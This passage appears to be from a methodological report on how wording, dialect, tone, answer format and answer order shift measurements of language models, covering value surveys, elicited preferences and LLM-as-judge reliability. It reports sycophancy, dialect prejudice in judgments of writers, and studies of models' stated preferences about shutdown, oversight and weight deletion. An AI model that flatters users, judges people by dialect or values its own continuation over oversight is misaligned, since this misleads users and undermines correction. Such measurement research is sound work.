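A user can remove an insult from a request more easily than a dialect, which may be their normal way of writing. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) linked the dialect of a text to language models' decisions about its writer. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models associate African American English with racial stereotypes.

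Decisions about a person differ from multiple-choice questions because the person's writing can be part of the evidence, as when a model judges a writer's character. Judging a writer differently because of dialect is an error only if the dialect is irrelevant to the decision. An employer who is told that an applicant speaks African American English has no reason to offer a worse job, so a model has no reason to recommend one after inferring the same fact from the applicant's grammar. A model would be justified in replying in the user's dialect, or in recognising that a word has a different meaning in it.

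The result dates from 2024, and the effect may well differ in size in current models. A replication would need speakers of the dialect to check that both versions of a text mean the same thing, because a mistranslation could otherwise look like prejudice.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Tone might affect how a model behaves towards the user even if it hardly affects test scores. In July 2026, a small team on a five-day training project tested this with 26 prompt variations, from formatting and typing errors to changes of sentiment and framing. They ran 14 models, old and new, on tests of honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other language models scored the replies.

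Most variations raised scores in some models and tests and lowered them in others. The team had expected more capable models to be less affected, and changes of tone and framing to matter more than typing errors, but found neither pattern.

The only consistent effect was that hypothetical framing raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. With 26 variations and three tests, a few of the 78 combinations would probably stand out by chance. Hypothetical framing also changes more than the wording. A user who asks what would follow if a claim were true hasn't asked whether it is true, so a model may reasonably go along with the premise.

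These mixed results don't rule out an effect of tone. The honesty and persuasion tests each used only two base prompts, and the sycophancy test used three. The team ran each original prompt 20 times but each variation only four times. For a yes-or-no score, four runs can give only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. In the sycophancy test, rewording a prompt changed almost every model's scores more than rerunning it did. This suggests that wording had some effect, but that the direction varied between models.

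### Survey answers about values

Researchers also give language models surveys designed for people and compare the models' answers with those of people in different countries. These surveys have no correct answers, so Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the variation caused by a change of wording or tone with the variation between repeated runs and the differences between models.

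In one study, researchers asked 12 models ten survey questions, such as how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is justifiable. The questions stayed the same, but the system prompt came in three tones, called standard, friendly and combative. Each tone had ten versions with different descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" or "a world citizen", which made 30 system prompts per question.

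For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When GPT-4o chose between national goals, such as keeping order and protecting free speech, the three values were 0.42, 1.14 and 0.67. The ratio is about 2.3, so a single answer is weak evidence of how GPT-4o differs from other models on this question.

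The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). (Three more had no ratio because the model refused too often.) But the ratio includes repeat variation as well as the effect of wording. According to the paper's full table, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ alone exceeded the spread between models in only about 14 combinations. In most of the other 35, the ratio exceeded 1 only because of repeat variation.

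Even the smaller figure depends on more than wording. The researchers tested the prompts on open-weight models at temperature zero, which can exaggerate small shifts. For commercial models, they report using the default temperature, so $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ may already include some of the variation between repeated runs, which the ratio would then count twice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrates the difficulty. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, its answer under the first prompt differed from its answers under 25 of the other 29. However, the standard deviation was only 1.23 points, and one unusual answer to the first prompt would be enough to make most of the others count as different. Nguyen and Ahmad also report zero variation between repeated runs for Claude but describe that figure as a lower bound, so some of the 25 differences may have come from rerunning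 the model.

To measure the effect of tone alone, they use a map that places countries by their answers to the survey. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries, but moved a small Qwen model by at most 0.11. On average, both friendly and combative prompts pushed the models towards self-expression and secular values.

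However, the "combative" prompts weren't hostile. One told the model to answer "directly and decisively", and others asked it to be frank or bold. A person given such an instruction might reasonably avoid the middle of a scale, so the instruction, rather than the tone, may explain part of the movement. The friendly prompts similarly asked for honest or genuine views. A better test of tone would change the greeting and formality without telling the model how to answer.

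## How the question format changes the preferences a model states

The value surveys described above use questions with a fixed set of answers. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two options, rank several, or say how much of one it would trade for another. An *instrument* is a procedure consisting of a question, an answer format and a scoring rule. An *elicited preference* is the ordering of options that a researcher infers from the answers.

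### Six instruments

The table shows how a researcher could use six common instruments to ask about the changes in the deployment example.

| Instrument | Example request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which would you prefer: memory between conversations, or a way to end abusive ones? | One choice per pair |
| Rating | From 1 to 5, how much would you like memory between conversations? | A number for each option |
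| Ranked list | Put these four changes in order, most important first. | An order |
| Free answer | What would you change about your deployment? | Text that someone has to interpret |
| Exchange rate | How many hours of free time would you give up for memory between conversations? | A price for one option in units of another |
| Intensity ramp | Collect as many points as you can. Option 3 earns the most, but you will lose your memory for *n* days. | The value of *n* at which the model gives up the points |

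A forced choice is easy to score, but it doesn't allow ties. Researchers also have to ask about each pair in both orders, or they may mistake position bias for a preference.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) report in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that the question format changed the measured bias enough to reverse some rankings. They compared rating, multiple-choice and open questions in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Because ratings depend on how a model uses the scale, they wrote each rating question with scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, and reversed every scale to catch models that favour high numbers regardless of what the numbers mean.

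In an intensity ramp, the researcher repeats the request with increasing penalties. If the model chooses option 3 every time at penalties of up to three days, half the time at four days and never at five, its threshold is about four days. The threshold depends partly on how strictly the model follows the instruction to collect points, since the points have no stated use.

### Turning choices into scores

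Forced choices produce a pile of wins and losses, which a statistical model can turn into one score per option. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model of lists when only two items are left, where $e^{u_i}$ is the weight of item $i$. Software finds the scores $u_i$ that make the observed choices most likely.

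Suppose a model chooses memory over clearer instructions in 80% of runs, and clearer instructions over a way to end conversations in 60%. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the model should choose memory over a way to end conversations at odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If it does, one set of scores fits all three comparisons, but if it chooses memory only 40% of the time, no set fits them well.

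A *Thurstonian model* reaches similar scores by another route. It treats the value of each option as varying from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The option with the higher value on that occasion wins, so

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

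In both models, adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the researcher has to choose which option counts as zero. The gaps between scores also grow when the language model chooses more consistently, even if its ranking of the options stays the same. If a new answer format raised the 80% in the example to 95%, the gap between memory and clearer instructions would grow from 1.4 to 2.9, even though memory would still come first.

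### Coherence within one instrument

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known result from forced choices, that larger models have more coherent preferences. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the study asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, then fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices. Larger models' choices fitted a single scale better, and models from different families converged on similar values. The fit held up when the researchers rephrased the questions, changed capital letters and option labels, added unrelated text before the question, and translated the questions into seven languages.

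All of those variations kept the forced choice, so ratings or free answers might still give a different order. Easy comparisons may explain part of the good fit. Models from different families rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. A list with many such pairs can fit one scale well even if the model's choices between closely matched outcomes, such as memory and clearer instructions, are much less stable.

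### Multiple choice against open answers

A year earlier, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had shown that a change of format could reverse a model's opinion. The study used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four levels of agreement, with no neutral option, and receive an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

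Without an instruction to pick an option, all ten models in the study often failed to pick one. Four never picked one, and the most compliant model did so 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of these unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. An instruction to pick an option therefore removed objections that many models would otherwise have stated.

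Röttger and colleagues then tested two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They presented each statement in ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt and ten open-ended prompts, such as a request for a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement.

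The one-way movement from agreement to disagreement suggests that the formats differ in how readily they produce agreement, whatever the statement is about. Röttger and colleagues report that free answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But if the models only moved that way, the political direction of the shift depends on which statements they had agreed with at first. The open prompts also changed the task, since a blog post has an audience, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

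Small rewordings of the multiple-choice prompt, such as "view" for "opinion", also produced contradictions. At least one of the ten versions contradicted another on 14 statements for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. These counts are similar to those for format but use a looser standard, because a change between formats counted only if most of the ten answers switched sides. The researchers also used temperature zero, which exaggerates small shifts.

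### Short choices against ordered arguments

The length of a free answer can also matter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The models either chose an action or wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred most.

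The two formats needed different scoring rules. Each action in the data set has a list of values, such as honesty and courage for disclosure, and independence and privacy for silence. For short answers, Nair and Wang treated each action as a team of values and used TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. For long answers, GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

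Short-answer scores correlated only weakly with long-answer scores. Scores from lists of five arguments also agreed only weakly with those from longer lists, while scores from lists of 10 and 20 agreed better with each other. Models trained further after the initial text-prediction stage were somewhat more consistent between short and long answers.

Weak correlations don't show that the format changed the models' values by the same amount, because noise lowers a correlation as well. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, meaning the correlation of each with a repeat of itself, then

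$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If two measures of the same thing each have a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at only 0.5. Nair and Wang checked the consistency of repeated long answers and found that it was low for OLMo 7B. They suggest this as a possible reason for the model's weak correlation between formats.

Scoring adds another difficulty, because a model that chooses disclosure in a short answer gets credit for every value listed for that action, whatever its reason. A model that chose disclosure only to be honest would also score higher for courage. A long answer about honesty would then appear to contradict the short one on courage, even if the model gave both for the same reason.

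### Free text against JSON

In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of two tasks they wanted to do, using different answer formats but the same scoring model. Ten of the 12 tasks were examples Anthropic had published of what an earlier Claude model liked most and least, from designing a deep-sea creature to planning attacks on nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text, which another model then interpreted, or in JSON that forced them to pick one of the tasks.

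The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with "Do nothing" set to zero. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats and in both models, so changing the format did not change which tasks the models rated above doing nothing. The sizes of the scores often differed, sometimes by more than the statistical uncertainty.

Agreement on the signs is a fairly easy test to pass here, because half of the ten specific tasks were seriously harmful and the others harmless. The differences in size are also hard to interpret. A format that makes models choose more consistently stretches all the scores, which may explain part of the difference. If this were the only cause, every score would grow by the same factor, which the experimenter could check. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, an objection that the JSON format hid. These refusals left little free-text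 data for ranking the harmful tasks.

### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

A researcher can offer a model two options and also let it decline to choose between them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared *stated* and *revealed* preferences. For stated preferences, 24 models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. For revealed preferences, the models chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. Some versions forced a choice, while others also allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

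In the abstract comparisons, every model gave neutral answers for at least 48.2% of pairs, and some gave them for all pairs. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers, ranked the values by the remaining choices, and compared that ranking with the one from forced choices in the dilemmas. The rank correlation was generally higher across models than when both parts used forced choice. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

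A plausible explanation is that models choose almost arbitrarily when they have to compare two values they would otherwise call equal. Leaving out those comparisons makes the stated ranking less noisy, so it better predicts the choices in the dilemmas. But the study had to drop models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so the gain applies only to models that still made some choices.

When the dilemmas also offered neutral answers, the correlation between stated values and behaviour fell to around zero or below for many models. However, several models now declined to choose in most dilemmas, and one group of small Mistral models did so in nearly all of them. The dilemmas in which these models did take a side are too few to give a dependable ranking of 16 values, and they aren't typical of the full set. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models' stated values had nothing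 to do with their behaviour.

The low correlations result partly from discarding the neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that future measures should include those answers.

### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Comparisons between studies can't show how much the instrument matters, because the studies usually differ in other ways too. Hung (2026) gives an example in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of their combinations of model and category, which seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But the two teams used different models, outcomes and instruments, any of which could explain the disagreement.

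Hung therefore tested the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes with five instruments. The outcomes included shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work, memory across conversations, and being able to leave a distressing interaction. The instruments were a forced choice, a ramp with numbered levels, a ramp with levels described in words, a direct question about exchange rates, and a request to predict a choice the model was about to make. Hung applied each instrument five times to every outcome and model, which totaled 11,400 scored requests.

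Thresholds and exchange rates have different units, so Hung first put each model's scores on each instrument onto a common scale. The analysis then divided the variance into five parts:

| Source | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | A ranking that all models share on all instruments |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.3124 | Changes of ranking that an instrument causes in all models alike |
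| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | Differences between models that hold across instruments |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.1963 | Differences between models that change with the instrument |
| Repeat variation | 0.3279 | Differences between runs |

The headline result compares the two parts that concern differences between models:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279} = 0.876$$

So 87.6% of the differences between models' preferences depended on the instrument. Noise can raise this share even when the instrument has no effect, but when Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size with no instrument effect, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 78.4% and 93.4% when any one instrument or model was left out.

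### The generalisability coefficient

The same variances show how far a model's results would repeat with other instruments. The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of the variance in a measured profile that would reappear with a fresh set of instruments and runs. A profile here is the pattern of one model's scores over the 15 outcomes, compared with the other models' patterns. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ runs of each,

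$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_in_r}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the part for model and outcome, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the part that also involves the instrument, and $\sigma^2_e$ repeat variation. For one run of one instrument,

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.1963+0.3279} = 0.051$$

For Hung's five instruments with five runs each,

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.0393+0.0131} = 0.348$$

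The usual standard for decisions about individual cases is a coefficient of 0.80. The formula implies that a study with five runs per instrument would need 38 instruments to reach it. Even an unlimited number of runs of one instrument would raise the coefficient only to 0.124.

Hung says the figure of 0.051 applies to the published studies that use one instrument, but it is too pessimistic for studies with many repetitions. Trhlik and colleagues, for instance, asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times in every context they tested. The ceiling of 0.124 is a better guide for such studies, although it is still very low.

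All of these figures concern differences between models. The five models in the main analysis had similar average profiles (correlations of 0.62 to 0.95), so there was little difference to detect. Someone who wants to know how a single model ranks the outcomes can also count the shared ranking (0.1883) as signal, but must then count the changes that an instrument causes in all models alike (0.3124) as error. By the same method, the coefficient becomes 0.21 for one run of one instrument and 0.65 for Hung's design, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 instruments. One instrument is still not enough, but the problem is much less severe than the headline figure suggests.

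The coefficient also varied between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for four outcomes: deletion of the model's weights (its trained parameters), reduced computing power, leaving a distressing interaction, and memory across conversations. The last two closely match items in the deployment example. The coefficient would also be zero if all the models valued memory equally, so a zero doesn't mean that they were indifferent to it. Each coefficient is based on only five models, so the values are rough.

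### What Hung's instruments measured

The five instruments fall into groups according to how they rank outcomes. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the predicted choice gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the ramp that used numbered levels and at −0.29 with the ramp that used levels in words. Hung worded the favourable end of the verbal ramp and cautions that an error there could explain the negative correlation.

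Even without an error, the forced choice and the ramps may measure different things. A forced choice compares two outcomes directly. A ramp measures how far an outcome can go before the model gives up points, so the result depends on the levels the researcher chose. If the third level is three days for loss of memory but three years for repetitive work, the same threshold on both doesn't mean the same strength of preference. Such mismatches could produce a correlation near zero between two reasonable rankings. They can't easily explain the 87.6%, though, because they would affect all models in much the same way, and that figure includes only differences between models.

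The work is a preprint from a short research sprint. Its main analysis excluded three of the eight models because it needed a score in every cell. Hermes, a variant of Llama, often hit the length cap, and Llama 3.1 itself also left some cells empty. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of requests and answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Those zeros could mean either that it would trade nothing or that it rejected the question.

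Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions but stayed in the analysis. Once its scores were on the common scale, its few nonzero answers would have accounted for all the variation, which may have exaggerated the effect of those questions. This can't be the main explanation for the result, because the figure stayed above 78% when either Gemini or the exchange-rate questions were removed.

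Anthropic has promised to interview models about their preferences before it retires them and to publish the answers. Hung also ran an interview based on that promise but left it out of the analysis because it produced text rather than scores. An interview is another kind of instrument, and its results might agree with some, all or none of the other five.

### Wording and deployment context

Hung used only one wording for each instrument, so some of the apparent effect of the instruments could come from their phrasing. Other studies suggest that phrasing alone usually matters less than the instrument. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between two countries on each of six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. They asked the question either alone or as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

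For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested paraphrases and different temperatures. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's choices changed by a statistically significant amount.

| What changed | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

If nothing had an effect, about 5% of comparisons would pass this test by chance. Temperature comparisons passed no more often than that, and three out of 30 is only weak evidence that paraphrasing has an effect. These figures count detectable changes and don't measure their size, but the gap between context and paraphrase is too large to dismiss.

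In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes in five contexts. The outcomes included deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and the prevention of the AI's own shutdown. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes, which the researchers calculated as ratios of Thurstonian scores, changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

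That ratio compares the two most extreme of the five contexts. The typical factor between two contexts was 1.55. Ratios also become very large when the score in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs in Mistral Small 4 changed more than a hundredfold.

Changing the context changes more than the surface of the question. A person might rank causes differently in a school essay than in a Reddit post because the readers differ, and the video script requires the model to speak as the user. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. Their baseline, the question with no task around it, isn't neutral either. It produced formal, cautious reasoning, and only the Reddit context produced rankings that differed more from the rest.

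The models in the study normally reasoned for up to 768 tokens before they chose. When the researchers required an immediate single-token answer instead, they found the same general patterns, so the effect of context doesn't depend on written reasoning.

Rewording a question may matter more when there is no strong reason to choose either option. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of baby names, invented city names or plain numbers, using 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Some tendencies were strong. Across all wordings combined, each of the five models preferred the larger number in 70% to 79% of pairs. But small changes to the question could strengthen or weaken such tendencies, often for no obvious reason. Sometimes the reason was clear.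 For example, asking which item the model would "select first" might favour names early in the alphabet, but this is not really the same as asking which item it prefers.

Models also differ in how sensitive they are to paraphrasing. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed the answers "Yes", "No" and "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed theirs more.

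### Similar answers, different scores

Answers that look stable individually can still add up to a different result. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (October 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large. They reworded the English statements by machine-translating them into German and back. Each model answered every statement four times in each version, at a temperature of 0.5.

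Average answers to the original and reworded statements had a correlation of 0.92 across all five models. But the economic scores of four models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The five models' scores on the original English version ranged from −6.3 to −4.9, so rewording could move a model further than the 1.4-point gap between the most and least left-wing models.

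Both results can be true because small changes in the same political direction add up in the economic score but barely affect the correlation. The correlation covers all 62 statements and depends mostly on whether the model still agrees with the same ones. The economic score adds up the contributions of only 18 statements and divides the sum by eight, so if each contribution moves one point to the right, the score moves 2.25 points to the right.

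The researchers collected the answers to the two versions in separate sessions, and they don't attribute the differences to wording alone. Machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some statements. Still, the models remained on the left in all three languages tested (English, Spanish and French), though their order was much less stable. Compared with English, four or five of the ten pairs swapped places in Spanish or French, but some of them had been nearly tied.

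The rewording also reduced a difference between languages to almost exactly zero. With the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further to the right in Spanish than in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found no rightward shift when they used a different political questionnaire.

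## Model judgments used to grade other models

Developers also use models' preferences to grade other models. A *model judge* can compare two answers or score a single one. Unlike the judge in Hua and colleagues' study, it often has no correct answer to check against. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that such comparisons can provide automatic evaluation of models and feedback for training. If the wording or order of the judge's prompt changes its verdict, it may also change how the models rank and what the next model learns.

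### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether model X or model Y answers its customers better.

1. Both models answer the same customer's question.
2. Software copies the question and both answers into a prompt and labels the answers A and B. One has to come first, so position bias can enter here. The judge also sees how long each answer is and how it is laid out.
3. The prompt tells the judge what to decide, for example "Which answer is more helpful?" A paraphrase may produce a different verdict.
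4. The prompt sets the verdict format. It may demand a single letter, ask for reasons first or allow a tie.
5. Software reads the verdict, converts the letter back to X or Y and adds it to the count. X's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins.

If the format doesn't allow ties, wording or order may determine which of two equally good answers a judge picks. A strict format can also produce unusable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small judge models for brief reasoning, a confidence score and a one-letter verdict. The three Qwen judges each gave usable verdicts in both answer orders for at least 2,380 of 2,400 comparisons, but the Llama judge did so for only 1,831.

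### The Prompt Lottery study

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which appeared in October 2026, tested what happens when only the judge's instructions change. The researchers took existing judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. One paraphrase changed the question of whether a response was "understandable" to whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which the researchers acknowledge may set a higher bar. Human annotators rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100.

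Five models judged answers from 12 data sets, using every version of the prompts. They gave yes-or-no verdicts or ratings on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, rather than comparing answers in pairs.

When the researchers repeated the same prompt at a temperature close to zero, the verdicts had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89. Across paraphrases, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, though its detailed results average 0.40. But repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of 0.39, so rewording changed verdicts about as much as ordinary random sampling does. People who rated answers under the different wordings reached 0.80, but the paper describes the human figures as normalized to a range of 0 to 1, so they may not be directly comparable to the model figures.

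Agreement across paraphrases varied by task. Kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, 0.47 for correctness and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue response.

Kappa can be low even when few verdicts change. If a judge says "no" to 5% of answers under each of two wordings, and the verdicts agree on 93% of answers, kappa is only 0.26, because most of that agreement would occur by chance. On yes-or-no tasks, the verdict from the original prompt matched the majority verdict of the five versions in 94.7% of cases. On ratings, the match rate was only 44%, largely because in 41% of cases no rating won a majority.

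Rewording could also change which model ranked highest. On a set of factual questions, the rankings of four models had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.18 across paraphrases, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. Judgments of individual answers were generally more stable for correctness than for dialogue, so the factual rankings may have been unstable because the four models' scores were close together.

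To find out what makes a judge prompt dependable, the researchers coded 50 prompts on six features: the role given to the judge, the grammar of the instruction, the layout of the criteria, the strictness of the output format, the amount of context and the register. None consistently raised agreement between different models using the same prompt. The test could easily have missed moderate effects, because each task had only about five prompts. With so few, even grouping the prompts at random would account for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in agreement.

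The proposed remedy is to combine the verdicts from all five versions. On three data sets, the original prompt's ratings correlated with human judgments at 0.42 to 0.49, and the average of the five versions reached 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only cases where more than half of the versions agreed raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but that rule discards about 41% of ratings, probably including many of the hardest cases. When the researchers kept the discarded cases and used the average for them, the correlation was higher than with simple averaging on one data set and lower on two. Most of the extra gain therefore seems to come from dropping difficult cases.

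Even the gain from averaging may not come from varied wording. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with asking the original question five times.

To reduce the number of requests, they trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority. They estimate that it cuts requests from five to about two and recovers 86% of the combined decisions. But this estimate applies the classifier's success rate on stable cases to all cases. On ratings, where the first verdict matched the majority only 44% of the time, the classifier's reported success rates imply about three requests.

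### Choices and ratings

Judges seem much less sensitive to wording when they choose between two answers than when they give ratings. For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items in two wordings, and also repeated prompts without changing them. The table shows how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats.

| Task | Verdict | Agreement lost |
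|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

When the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points. A wider scale leaves more room for a judge's ratings to be inconsistent, and most of the inconsistent ratings differed by only one point. This may partly explain the large effects in the Prompt Lottery study, which relied heavily on ratings.

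The averages leave out results where a judge gave the same judgment on fewer than 90% of repeats. Changes in wording can't lower such a judge's consistency much further, so its sensitivity to wording can look misleadingly small.

### Swapping the two answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that in studies of earlier judges, swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Its own tests of 16 judges, run in March and April 2026, found lower rates, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled with human preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. The researchers suppressed private reasoning in the models that use it, so the rates could differ in normal use.

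Small judge models still often change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. Shaik and colleagues' four judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, did so on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping it changed 19 to 47 of them, so the order caused the changes. On the pairs where the verdict changed, the first verdict had been right only about half the time.

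Other judges are less repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when the same requests were repeated at temperature zero, one judge gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items and another on 7.5%. If a judge like these changes its verdict after a single swap, the swap may not be the cause, since the verdict might have changed on a repeat anyway.

Random variation alone can't explain the highest flip rates. If a judge chooses the better answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older open-weight families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts and chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

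Some judges favour the second answer instead. In *BayesJudge* (2026), excluding ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice in 908 comparisons of summaries when the two summaries swapped places. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second.

Tests that use pairs of identical answers can understate how much answer order affects a judge's verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges on such pairs, but the judges could declare a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie, yet order affected their verdicts when one answer included what looked like citations.

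Flipped judgments can also cancel out in the totals. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order in two comparisons of coding agents, and none of its five measures changed direction.

### What one order does to a 55% win rate

Suppose X beats Y in 55% of comparisons, with X's answer always first and no ties allowed. Suppose also that swapping the answers would flip 20% of the verdicts. If a share $f$ of the flipped pairs go to whichever answer comes first, X's win rate in the other order is

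$$55 - 20f + 20(1-f) = 75 - 40f \text{ percent}$$

| Flipped pairs that favour the first answer | X first | X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Three quarters | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| None | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The reported 55% is therefore compatible with an average across both orders of anywhere from 45% to 65%. If every flip favours the first answer, X wins 35% of comparisons in both orders, Y wins 45% in both, and whichever answer is shown first wins the other 20%. Y is then ahead, although the one-order test shows X winning. Showing each model first half the time would estimate the average, whereas more comparisons in the same order would only measure the 55% more precisely.

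### Preference for longer answers

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). Researchers responded with a *length-controlled win rate*, a statistical estimate of the win rate with the effect of length removed.

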